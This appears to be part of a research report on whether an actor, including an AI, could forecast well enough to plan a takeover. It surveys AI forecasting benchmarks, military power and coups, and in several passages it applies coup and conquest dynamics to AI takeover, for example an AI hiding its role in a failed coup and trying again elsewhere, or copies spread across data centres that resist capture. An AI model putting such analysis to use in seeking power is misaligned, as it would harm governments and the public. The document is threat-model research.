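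Some decisions are also much easier to forecast than others. Dominus recounts that the Financial Times tested AI on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it forecast them as well as the market did. But the Federal Reserve's officials explain their thinking in public because they want people to anticipate their decisions, whereas someone deciding whether to betray a president has strong reason to hide their thinking.

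Trends can surprise forecasters too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen. But Alexander also reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Consulting more forecasters would not correct an error they all share.

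A strategist also needs conditional forecasts, which tournaments rarely include. Knowing whether a minister will sign if someone offers her a better job is more useful than knowing whether she will sign without the offer. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. An AI might match them at predicting the news and still be worse at predicting the effects of its own actions.

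### Choosing events that are easy to predict

A forecaster in a tournament has to answer whatever the organisers ask, but a planner can choose a route that depends on the more predictable events. Prediction markets show that people can often tell which events are more predictable. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million contracts, over periods from hours to years, and found them highly calibrated. For example, events priced at 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time.

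Well-calibrated forecasts are not enough to make a plan work if the events it depends on are too uncertain. A plan that needs ten independent events will succeed 11 per cent of the time if each has an 80 per cent chance, but 74 per cent of the time if the planner can find ten that each have a 97 per cent chance. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of certainty, so events this predictable are common, but it is much less clear that they include the events a takeover would need. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

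### An extra day of hurricane warning

Weather forecasting has a firmer limit than political forecasting because the atmosphere is chaotic, but weather forecasts are still improving. Three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

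The horizon formula shows why this gain is compatible with chaos. Suppose that errors in a storm's predicted position double every two days. To make the third day's forecast as accurate as the second day's used to be, a forecaster has to cut the initial error (including, roughly, the error from the model's own flaws) by a factor of √2, or about 29 per cent. The errors still double every two days. Each further day requires cutting the remaining error by another 29 per cent, so gaining ten days would mean dividing the original error by 32. In the real atmosphere, the later cuts would gain less time because the smallest errors grow fastest.

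Three days is also well short of two weeks, the usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast. Meteorologists understood the physics, had satellites and supercomputers, and got feedback on their forecasts every day, yet they still made errors that a better model could avoid. It would be surprising if political forecasters, who have much less to work with, had already eliminated nearly all of their avoidable errors.

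Errors may be harder to remove from forecasts of political events than from weather forecasts. A weather model can learn from decades of measurements of the atmosphere, which obeys the same physical laws throughout. Nobody has a comparable record of generals deciding whether to mutiny, and generals who read a forecast may act differently because of it.

### Finding the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still consistent with the scores. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions but has not clearly passed them. People and AI systems are very different kinds of forecaster, so their similar accuracy may mean that both have reached the limit of how accurately these events can be forecast. But they also read the same news and, on ForecastBench, see the same prices, so they could be missing the same things.

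It is unclear whether newer models are still forecasting better than older ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179 on 1,499 questions, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 (lower is better). But when Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt in spring 2026, the best used GPT-5.1 and scored slightly higher than a similar bot that used the newer GPT-5.2, though the difference could easily be luck. All of these models are now old. Wilson reports that the bot team's score against the professionals has more recently improved from −1.25 to −0.26, but this gain is too small to show whether progress is continuing or has stopped at about the human level.

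The best test would be to plot each new model's error against how far ahead it was forecasting. If new models forecast events six months away as well as old ones forecast events three months away, the old ones had not reached the ceiling on accuracy. Hurricane forecasts have improved in this way, over their own time scale. If models that are much better at other work keep producing the same error curve, the ceiling is probably real. Forecasts could also improve for events a month away while remaining no better than the base rate for events two years away. That would help an actor that can correct its plan as it goes, but not one that has to commit years ahead.

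Simulated worlds can provide some of this evidence sooner. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) gave models reports on a simulated world and asked about its present and future. Nine selected models answered questions about the present almost perfectly. Their average scores on questions about the future ranged from 0.220 to 0.313 (lower is better), and the worst model would have done better by always answering 50 per cent. The models' errors were larger for more distant events.

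Researchers can also run a simulated world many times from the same starting point. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. If a city falls in 700 of 1,000 runs, q is about 0.7, and the best possible average score on that question is about 0.21. Anything above that is avoidable error, which nobody can measure directly for a real coup. However, the game may be easier to predict than world politics. Researchers who begin testing two-year forecasts of real events now will not have the results until the end of 2028.

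## Whether material superiority decides wars

Across two centuries of conflicts, political scientists' usual measure of strength has been a very poor guide to who wins. This matters for prediction because, if the better-supplied side nearly always wins, a planner might be able to count weapons and factories instead of forecasting what any one general will decide.

### What the standard index counts

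Most researchers use the Composite Indicator of National Capability to measure material strength. It combines a country's shares of six world totals. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online book on conflict research, lists these as military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. A country with 10 per cent of each scores 0.10. To compare two countries, researchers calculate a capability ratio by dividing one country's score by the sum of both. A country that scores 0.10 against an opponent's 0.05 has a ratio of 0.67.

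In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. They then used the six components as separate predictors in machine-learning models. The resulting score, which estimates each side's chance of winning, was an order of magnitude better. The index therefore lost useful information by combining the components crudely.

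A tenfold improvement on a measure that predicts almost nothing may still be modest. If the capability ratio removed 2 per cent of a forecaster's error, for example, the new score would remove about 20 per cent and leave about 80 per cent. In addition, most militarised disputes end in stalemate without becoming wars, so failing to predict their outcomes is weak evidence that superior armies lose wars.

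It is also unclear how much the choice of measure matters. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that the measures are strongly correlated, so replacing one with another is unlikely to change most results. But when Carroll and Kenkel put their score into 18 published analyses, the fit usually improved. Both could be right, because any sensible measure ranks the United States above Fiji, but the measures may disagree about closely matched rivals.

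### Large populations and spare resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley blames the standard index's failures on the way it counts a large population as pure gain, even though a government also has to feed, police and protect those people. He multiplies GDP by GDP per person to get a rough measure of the resources left over, and finds that this predicts the winners of disputes and wars better than the index does. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) instead subtract the cost of bare subsistence from GDP. The table applies these measures to two invented countries, with subsistence at $600 a person.

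| Measure | Large, poor country | Small, rich country | Stronger country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 400 million | 40 million | Large, by 10 times |
| GDP | $400 billion | $320 billion | Large, by 1.25 times |
| GDP minus subsistence | $160 billion | $296 billion | Small, by 1.85 times |
| GDP × GDP per person | 400 | 2,560 | Small, by 6.4 times |

China and Britain were in roughly this position when they fought the first Opium War in 1839–42. China had the larger economy and lost.

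Beckley's formula is a rule of thumb. Doubling everyone's income quadruples a country's score, while doubling its population at the same income only doubles it, and no theory of war requires exactly those proportions. Income may also reflect other advantages, such as better-educated officers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) mentions democratic institutions, Western culture and good relations between soldiers and civilians as other explanations scholars have offered. If Beckley is right about spare resources, though, a largely automated economy would be stronger than its GDP suggests, because it would have relatively few people to support.

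### How armies use what they have

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the military analyst Stephen Biddle sorts theories of victory by whether they credit numbers, technology, or force employment. Force employment is the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. In *Military Power* (2006, first published in 2004), Biddle argues that it mattered more than numbers or technology in twentieth-century wars.

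By 1914, guns had become so deadly that it was suicidal for massed soldiers to cross open ground. Some armies adapted by using cover, spreading out, and firing on the defenders to keep their heads down while small groups advanced. They also defended in depth and held troops in reserve. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. An army that masters them can survive long enough to use its numbers, but one that doesn't is fully exposed to enemy fire. Superior numbers can therefore be "decisive or almost irrelevant", depending on how the two sides fight. Biddle thinks anyone who counted equipment would have overrated the Iraqi army of 1991 and underrated the North Vietnamese army of 1965–72.

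Even precise bombing did not remove the need for these skills. In November 2001, Taliban fighters near the Afghan village of Bai Beche survived more than two days of American air strikes, and the Northern Alliance, America's local ally, had to overrun them on the ground.

Biddle's argument is a reason to doubt that counting factories can predict who wins wars, but it gives much less support to the view that particulars decide them. The skill of ten thousand sergeants at moving under fire is itself an aggregate, which a planner can estimate from exercises, and one sergeant's mistake rarely matters. An AI might adopt the modern system more easily than a human army does, since it could copy good tactics to every drone. But the drones would then share any flaw in those tactics, so their failures would not average out.

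Aggregates in war can also be hard to forecast. Before the Gulf War of 1991, analysts estimated American casualties with computer models, historical analogies and professional judgement. Biddle reports that the closest estimate was more than twice the true figure, the next best was too high by a factor of six, and some official projections were too high by a factor of more than 200. A planner who underestimated casualties as badly might start a war with heavier losses than their side could bear.

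Biddle's theory covers only conventional land warfare. It excludes guerrilla war, war at sea, the bombing of civilian targets, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, all of which could be part of a war for control of the world.

### Confrontations that never become wars

Statistics about wars omit most of the cases in which one side was so strong that the other gave in. Suppose that a powerful state makes demands on 1,000 weaker ones. In 900 cases, the weaker government sees that it would lose and concedes. The other 100 governments have mountains, a loyal ally or some other advantage that measures of material strength leave out, so they fight, and half of them win. The powerful state gets its way 950 times. But the record of wars contains only 50 victories and 50 defeats, so a researcher who studied only the wars would conclude that material strength did not help predict who won.

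Some evidence suggests that states choose their fights carefully. In *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976*, Maoz (1983) tried to explain why the states that start disputes are disproportionately likely to win them. They might be stronger, or they might care more about the outcome. An index of steel production and troop numbers could measure their strength but not how much they care.

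*The Balance of Power and War* examines who fought whom between 1816 and 2014. States were more likely to start a confrontation when they were stronger than their opponent, yet very unequal pairs of states fought less often than equal ones. The chapter treats these results as contradictory, but both can be true. Suppose two equal states each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the other in a given year, so the chance of an attack by either is about 2 per cent. If one grows much stronger, its chance of attacking might rise to 1.2 per cent while its opponent's falls to 0.4 per cent, which reduces the combined chance to about 1.6 per cent. In the actual data, the effects of power were too small to have much practical importance.

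Material superiority is therefore probably more useful than the war statistics suggest. A would-be dominator still should not expect 900 out of 1,000 governments to concede, because a government that would give up a border province may fight to avoid permanent subjection.

### Production in the Second World War

In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, 2.4 times as many as the roughly 68,000 built by Germany and Japan. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), the historian Richard Overy argues that the outcome of the war was still far from certain in early 1942, although this advantage can make an Allied victory look inevitable in hindsight. He argues that the Allies had to learn to turn their resources into forces that could beat the German and Japanese armies.

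Resources did not even determine how many weapons a country made. The Soviet Union had less than a third of Germany's steel in 1943 but built more tanks, partly because its factories concentrated on a few simple designs. A capability index that counts steel would therefore have overstated Germany's strength in tanks.

The battle of Midway, in June 1942, is a good test of whether an unpredictable event could have outweighed industrial production. American dive-bombers caught three Japanese aircraft carriers at a vulnerable moment and wrecked them within minutes, then wrecked a fourth later that day. If the bombers had missed, Japan might have kept the initiative in the Pacific for another year. But the United States commissioned more than a dozen large Essex-class carriers before the war ended, and Japan could not have built nearly as many. An American defeat at Midway would probably have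 lengthened the war without changing the winner.

Higher production could not so easily make up for decisions about who would fight. In May 1940 the British cabinet discussed whether to explore peace terms with Germany. In December 1941 Hitler declared war on the United States, although no treaty required it. Without the United States, Allied aircraft production in 1944 falls to about 67,000, slightly less than the total for Germany and Japan. This comparison overstates the effect of Hitler's decision, because Japan had already attacked the United States, which would have used many of its aircraft against Japan anyway. Still, the Allies' large material advantage depended partly on particular choices by a few people.

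### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some conquerors have won without a large material advantage at the start. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean all began with far fewer soldiers than their opponents. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo revisits a 2020 essay that used these cases to respond to a simple model of takeover, in which an actor can conquer the world only once it is stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo kept the same overall view after reading more of the history.

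Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and seized the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, that November, but this did not secure the empire. In 1520 the people of its capital, Tenochtitlan, rose against the Spaniards, Moctezuma died, and Cortés fled with heavy losses. He returned in 1521, after smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the city's defenders. The roughly 900 Spaniards in the final siege may have made up only 2 per cent of the attackers, which would put the whole force at about 45,000.

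Cortés therefore had a large army by the time he won, made up mostly of the Aztecs' enemies and former subjects. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, treats the empire as a case study in hegemony and defection. The simple model is wrong about what an actor needs at the start, because Cortés recruited most of his strength along the way, but it is less wrong about what he needed at the end. His success also depended on a decision by the leaders of his most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, who could have chosen to destroy him instead.

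Disease is the main rival explanation for the conquests. Smallpox weakened Tenochtitlan, and an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, setting off a civil war between two of the emperor's sons. Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, in 1532 with only 168 men.

Afonso's victories are harder to attribute to disease, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and some local help, and between 1510 and 1515 he took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz. But his aim was more limited than that of Cortés or Pizarro. The Portuguese did not try to govern India, and they could supply a coastal fortress by sea and defend it with naval guns. Afonso also benefited from being able to try again after a defeat. His enemies drove him out of Goa a few months after he first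 took it, but he sailed back later that year and recaptured it.

A more general problem is that these three men are famous because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons and horses, and only four are known to have reached Mexico alive. Estimating how often a small force can conquer a large society would require a list of all attempts, including the forgotten ones. Spanish writers' explanations of why their side won also deserve some suspicion. Gardiner notes that these writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they were fighting.

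### Ukraine, Afghanistan and the problem of ruling

Russia's economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's in 2021, but its army failed to take Kyiv the following year. Russia had not turned its economic advantage into a similar advantage on the battlefield. It invaded with fewer than 200,000 troops, about as many as Ukraine had in its regular forces. Foreign governments soon began sending Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money.

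Russia and Ukraine each built more than a million drones in 2024, according to their governments, yet the front moved slowly that year. Drones made it very dangerous to mass troops in the open, much as machine guns and artillery did in 1914. Producing weapons in enormous numbers does not bring a quick victory if the other side is producing them on a similar scale.

A leader with 90 per cent of world output would have the same nine-to-one advantage over everyone else that Russia had over Ukraine. But it would be in a much better position than Russia, because its opponents would have no outside economy to turn to for help.

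Wars between even less equal opponents show that winning a war doesn't guarantee control of the country afterwards. In 2001, the American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban government in about two months. Twenty years later, the Taliban retook Kabul. This is good evidence that an advantage in output doesn't produce obedience by itself. But the United States had committed only a small part of its resources, and losing did not threaten its survival. An actor determined to rule the world might commit far more and be far more brutal, so Afghanistan is weak evidence that such an actor would fail.

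The Spaniards ruled Mexico for three centuries after they won, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could not tolerate holdouts for decades, as Spain could, if they were able to develop weapons that threatened it.

### How large an advantage is enough

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much superiority would compensate for bad luck or bad generalship. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it during the First World War. Suppose that armies of size A and B shoot at each other, and that each soldier destroys enemies at a rate of α in the first army and β in the second:

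dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

An army of A soldiers, each with effectiveness α, beats an army of B soldiers, each with effectiveness β, if αA² is greater than βB². Because the formula squares the numbers, an army with twice as many soldiers can beat opponents who are each almost four times as effective, and an army with ten times as many can beat opponents who are each almost a hundred times as effective. If the soldiers fire blindly into an area instead of aiming at individual targets, numbers matter less, and the larger army needs a hundred times as many soldiers to overcome a hundredfold difference in effectiveness.

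Real battles fit these equations poorly, and Biddle criticises mathematical models of combat for concentrating on equipment. But the equations may help explain why a blunder that would ruin an army with a two-to-one advantage might hardly matter to one with a twenty-to-one advantage.

The historical record shows no clear ratio at which material superiority decides a war. An advantage of two or three to one in production, like the Allies' in 1944, can make up for a lost battle but not for the loss of a major ally. Russia's nine-to-one advantage in output was not enough, because it sent too small a force. If an actor can commit ten times its opponents' forces and uses them competently, and no outside power rescues its opponents, no single decision by an enemy general is likely to save a conventional army. The tenfold figure is a judgement based on a few cases and a crude model, and it could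 easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. No ratio in the record guarantees control after victory, and none of these cases tested whether superior production can overcome nuclear deterrence.

A large advantage also does not protect a side whose forces all depend on one person. If Atahualpa had 40,000 soldiers camped near Pizarro's 168 men, then by Lanchester's formula each Spaniard would have had to be about 57,000 times as effective as each Inca soldier to match them. The formula does not apply because Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa among attendants who were mostly unarmed, and the army outside did not attack while its ruler was a hostage. An AI with copies in many data centres would be harder to take hostage than Atahualpa. A company or government that controlled such an AI might be more vulnerable than the AI itself, if a few people could give the AI orders and someone else could capture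 or replace them.

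## How particular people and moments decide coups

Like Pizarro, coup plotters try to take over a large state by seizing a few people at its centre. The rest of the army could usually crush them, so the plotters need most soldiers to join them or stay out of the fight, unless machine forces can replace human supporters.

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions, plots that the authorities foil before anyone acts, and self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power.

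By this definition, there were 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and 227 succeeded. *Coups and regimes* reports a later count from the same data, with 491 attempts and 245 successes. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

Other researchers count coups differently. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) includes only military coups and requires the plotters to hold power for ten days. It also gives the totals from *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of why some coups succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which released new data in 2026, lists 281 conspiracies that never became open attempts.

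| Data | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Later count in *Coups and regimes* | Since 1950 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

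Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. But the lower figure, 41 per cent, is more relevant to someone deciding whether to start recruiting officers, because an informer can end a plot before any coup is attempted. Even that figure may be too high, since nobody knows how many plots fell apart unnoticed.

### Joining the side that seems to be winning

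Singh argues that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the other officers to do. An officer who backs the losing side risks prison or execution, and if neither side gives way, his soldiers may die in a civil war. This differs from the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most said their political beliefs had little influence on which side they chose.

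Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. Sutton (2016), reviewing the book in *Seizing Power*, reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". A radio or television station is a valuable target because each officer who hears a broadcast knows that the others have heard it too. Singh advises plotters to announce that the whole army supports them and that resistance is minor, even if neither is true, rather than air their grievances.

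Singh's theory explains how a few people could take over a country without occupying all of it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the interviewer asked whether plotters would have to storm every building where officials make and enforce laws, and Davidson used the theory to answer. The theory also helps explain why coups rarely involve much bloodshed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that the officers Singh interviewed were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

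Expectations like these can be sensitive to one person's choice. This example adapts one from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose 100 officers each have a threshold, the number of others who must join a coup before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The officer with a threshold of 0 starts the coup, the officer with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. But if the second officer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody follows the first officer and the coup ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of the officers' average willingness to rebel would almost certainly miss the change.

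The plotters could still save the coup by lying. If they convinced everyone that two officers had already joined, both officers with a threshold of 2 would join, and the rest would follow.

One officer matters this much only because each threshold belongs to only one person. Among 100,000 soldiers, somebody else would probably fill the gap. Even then, the result can depend on a small difference in how thresholds are spread. Suppose the thresholds of 100 officers follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and anyone at or below zero will start the coup. About four officers join if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all of them join if it is 13. A forecaster who knew the distribution could predict both results, but officers have good reason to hide their thresholds. A coup may also depend on a few dozen commanders with troops near the capital, too few for their differences to average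 out reliably.

### Generals succeed more often than captains

Singh classifies coups by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and officers ranked captain or below, or enlisted men, lead coups from the bottom. He finds that higher-ranking plotters are more likely to succeed, and argues that this is because they can more easily convince other officers that the coup's outcome is settled.

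Albrecht and colleagues divide plotters by political position instead. Their "elite officers" include defence ministers, heads of the armed forces and members of ruling juntas. They call everyone else a "combat officer", even a general without political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent.

The gap is large, but coordination is not the only possible cause. Sutton suggests that senior officers may simply command more force. The Strategy Bridge cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the broadcasts but loyalist officers still arrested them. Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, where ideology may have mattered less than elsewhere.

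Orbach's own research is on two coups in which ideology clearly mattered. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders began to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress them and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. The rebels regarded his authority as divine, so they could not continue once his wishes were clear. Singh could reply that every officer could infer from the emperor's order which side the others would take. That is probably true, but the order had this effect only because of what the officers believed about the emperor.

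### Turning points

An event is decisive if the coup would have ended differently without it. Nobody can rerun a coup to check, but the claim that an event was decisive is most convincing when the outcome was still uncertain just beforehand and nothing else was likely to produce the same result.

On 20 July 1944, conspirators trying to overthrow Hitler set off a bomb a few feet from him but failed to kill him. Orbach reports that both the plotters and their opponents thought the army would not follow the conspiracy while Hitler lived, and support collapsed after the radio announced his survival. We can therefore be very confident that his survival doomed the coup. We are much less certain that his death would have made it succeed, because the plotters had also failed to take the radio stations.

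In Spain on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards stormed parliament and held the deputies and the cabinet hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into Valencia. The plotters claimed to have King Juan Carlos's support, but he telephoned the regional commanders to deny it. After one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution. His opposition was very probably decisive, since many officers were waiting to find out what he wanted. No other regional commander had followed Milans del Bosch in the nearly seven hours before the broadcast, so the broadcast itself probably did not decide the outcome.

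The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance from its parliament in Moscow. According to Singh, Yeltsin's supporters won by spreading false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters had far more troops but came to doubt that the soldiers would obey, and they cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment. Arresting Yeltsin early might well have changed the result, though some commanders might still have refused to fire on civilians. Even a successful coup probably would not have preserved the Soviet Union for long, given its failing economy and the independence movements in its republics.

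Turkey's plotters followed much of Singh's advice in July 2016. They seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken power. But they failed to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who appeared on another channel through a mobile phone and called people into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer win by controlling a single channel.

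Erdoğan's call was less clearly decisive. The head of the armed forces had already refused to join, and the military later said only about 1.5 per cent of its personnel had taken part. That figure may make the coup look weaker than it was, because it leaves out officers who would have joined if the coup had been succeeding. Capturing Erdoğan at the start would probably have improved the plotters' chances considerably, but they might still have lost.

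South Korea's crisis of December 2024 was a self-coup, so it falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening and sent troops to the National Assembly. The assembly needed 151 of its 300 votes to end martial law. About 190 members got into the building, some by climbing over fences. They voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration.

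No single member's arrival was decisive, since the vote would still have passed if 39 of them had stayed away. The soldiers' delays and restraint are more likely to have been decisive. Helicopters carrying special forces had to wait for permission to enter restricted airspace over Seoul, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the members out. If the troops had seized the chamber quickly and forcefully, they would very probably have prevented the vote that night. Martial law might still have collapsed within days, because protesters were gathering and the leader of Yoon's own party opposed it.

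In October 2025, after more than two weeks of protests in Madagascar, soldiers from an army unit called CAPSAT refused to fire on the demonstrators and joined them. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and one of the unit's colonels, Michael Randrianirina, took power within days. The soldiers' decision almost certainly determined when Rajoelina fell, but it is less certain that it determined whether he fell, because the protests were already large and another unit might have changed sides.

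One lesson of these cases is that plotters should capture the leader, and statistics support it. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent. Part of the relationship may arise because well-organised plotters are better both at capturing leaders and at carrying out coups. Plotters can still follow this advice without a forecast. Yeltsin and Erdoğan were obvious targets, and plotters who had seized them would have had less need to predict what they would do. But a coup can have many such targets, and the plotters may misjudge one of them, as the Japanese rebels misjudged their emperor.

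### Why about half of coups succeed

Coups succeed about half the time. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that this rate reflects the plotters' risks and rewards rather than chance, because plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the danger.

In the simplest version of the argument, plotters gain B if they succeed and lose C if they fail. An attempt with probability p of success is worth making if pB is greater than (1 − p)C. They therefore launch when p reaches

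p = C/(B + C)

If failure would be as bad for plotters as success would be good, they launch a coup once its chance of success reaches 50 per cent, but if failure would be three times as bad, they wait for 75 per cent. A stronger government may make good opportunities rarer without changing the odds at which plotters act. This would explain why attempts have become less common while their success rate has barely changed.

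Suppose 1,000 groups of officers consider a coup. Nine hundred would each have a 10 per cent chance of success, so they do nothing. The other hundred would each have a 50 per cent chance, so they act, and about half succeed. A historian who studied only the attempts might conclude that coups are unpredictable, but anyone who knew the odds could have forecast with some confidence that most of the 900 would have failed if they had tried. The same kind of selection makes military power look less important in the records of wars than it is.

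Albrecht and colleagues' data also provide direct evidence that coup outcomes are partly predictable. A forecaster who gave every attempt in the data a 48 per cent chance of success would have a Brier score, which measures forecast error, of 0.250. If the forecaster knew only whether the leader was an elite officer, and gave attempts led by elite officers a 76.4 per cent chance and all others 29 per cent, the score would fall by more than a fifth, to 0.196.

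Capozza's argument could also explain the difference between these two groups. Generals who already have power and money have more to lose, so they might wait for better odds. To produce the observed rates, elite officers would have to regard failure as about 3.2 times as bad as success is good, and combat officers only about 0.4 times as bad. Capozza also notes that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often, which is evidence against Sutton's suggestion that generals win because they have more force.

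It seems odd, though, that a captain who might hang for failing would consider failure less than half as bad as success is good. Some captains may instead be overconfident, launching a coup when they think it has a 50 per cent chance of success but the real chance is 29 per cent. Others may act early because they expect to be arrested. The formula also gives only the minimum odds at which plotters should act, and a sudden opportunity, such as a president's trip abroad, might raise their chances well above that minimum.

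For similar reasons, we cannot infer from the historical success rate how well a better planner would do. An actor for whom failure was nine times as bad as success was good should wait for a 90 per cent chance of success, which might never come. An AI that could hide its part in a failed coup and try again in another country would lose less by failing. It might rationally attempt coups that a colonel would not risk, so a low success rate would not show that it planned badly.

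### When a regime is weak enough to fall

Capozza's simple formula treats the plotters' chance of success as given, but that chance depends partly on how many people join. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) model the decision to join as a global game, in which people who want to coordinate each have slightly different information about the situation. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of these people who must join the coup for it to succeed, and each of them receives a private estimate of θ. Those who join a successful coup gain b, and those who join a failed one lose k.

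Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above k/(b + k), which has the same form as Capozza's condition. To estimate that chance, an officer has to guess how many others will join. Suppose everyone's information is almost perfect and this officer's estimate is exactly at the borderline for joining. He cannot tell whether the others' estimates are slightly above or below his own, so any share of them, from nobody to everybody, seems equally likely to join. The chance that the share is at least θ is therefore 1 − θ. Setting this equal to k/(b + k) gives the strength of the strongest regime that will fall:

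θ* = b/(b + k)

If gains equal losses, the regime falls whenever the plotters need half of the potential participants or fewer. Everybody joins if they need 49 per cent, but nobody joins if they need 51 per cent.

So in this model the need to coordinate does not by itself make the outcome unpredictable. A forecaster who could measure θ to within five percentage points would be right about regimes with θ at 30 or 70 per cent, but could do little better than guess about those at 50. If plotters avoid obviously hopeless attempts, and very weak governments fall or make concessions before anyone attacks them, the coups that happen will tend to be those whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

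The two models have opposite predictions for how the success rate changes when the rewards of a coup increase. In Capozza's simple model, plotters accept worse odds, so a smaller share of attempts succeeds. In the global game, more people are willing to join, so stronger regimes fall and the success rate rises, other things being equal. The two effects could partly cancel out, which might also help explain why the success rate has been so stable.

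Baker and colleagues fitted their model to Cline Center data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. The data include 839 years in which a country had a coup or conspiracy, and a coup succeeded in 376 of them. Attempts were more common in countries that were poorer, less democratic or growing more slowly, and under newer regimes. In a simulation, making every country more democratic by one standard deviation reduced the number of coups by about 7 per cent. The model was much less informative about which attempts would succeed.

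Baker and colleagues assume that a coup attempt happens whenever the expected benefit is positive, so the finding that benefits determine the number of attempts follows partly from that assumption. They also find that 71 of 82 coups with broad participation succeeded, while all 198 narrow conspiracies failed. But the Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from successful coups, so the conspiracies failed at least partly by definition. Governments with more protections against coups, such as rival security forces, turned out to be weaker, perhaps because governments adopt them when they are in danger.

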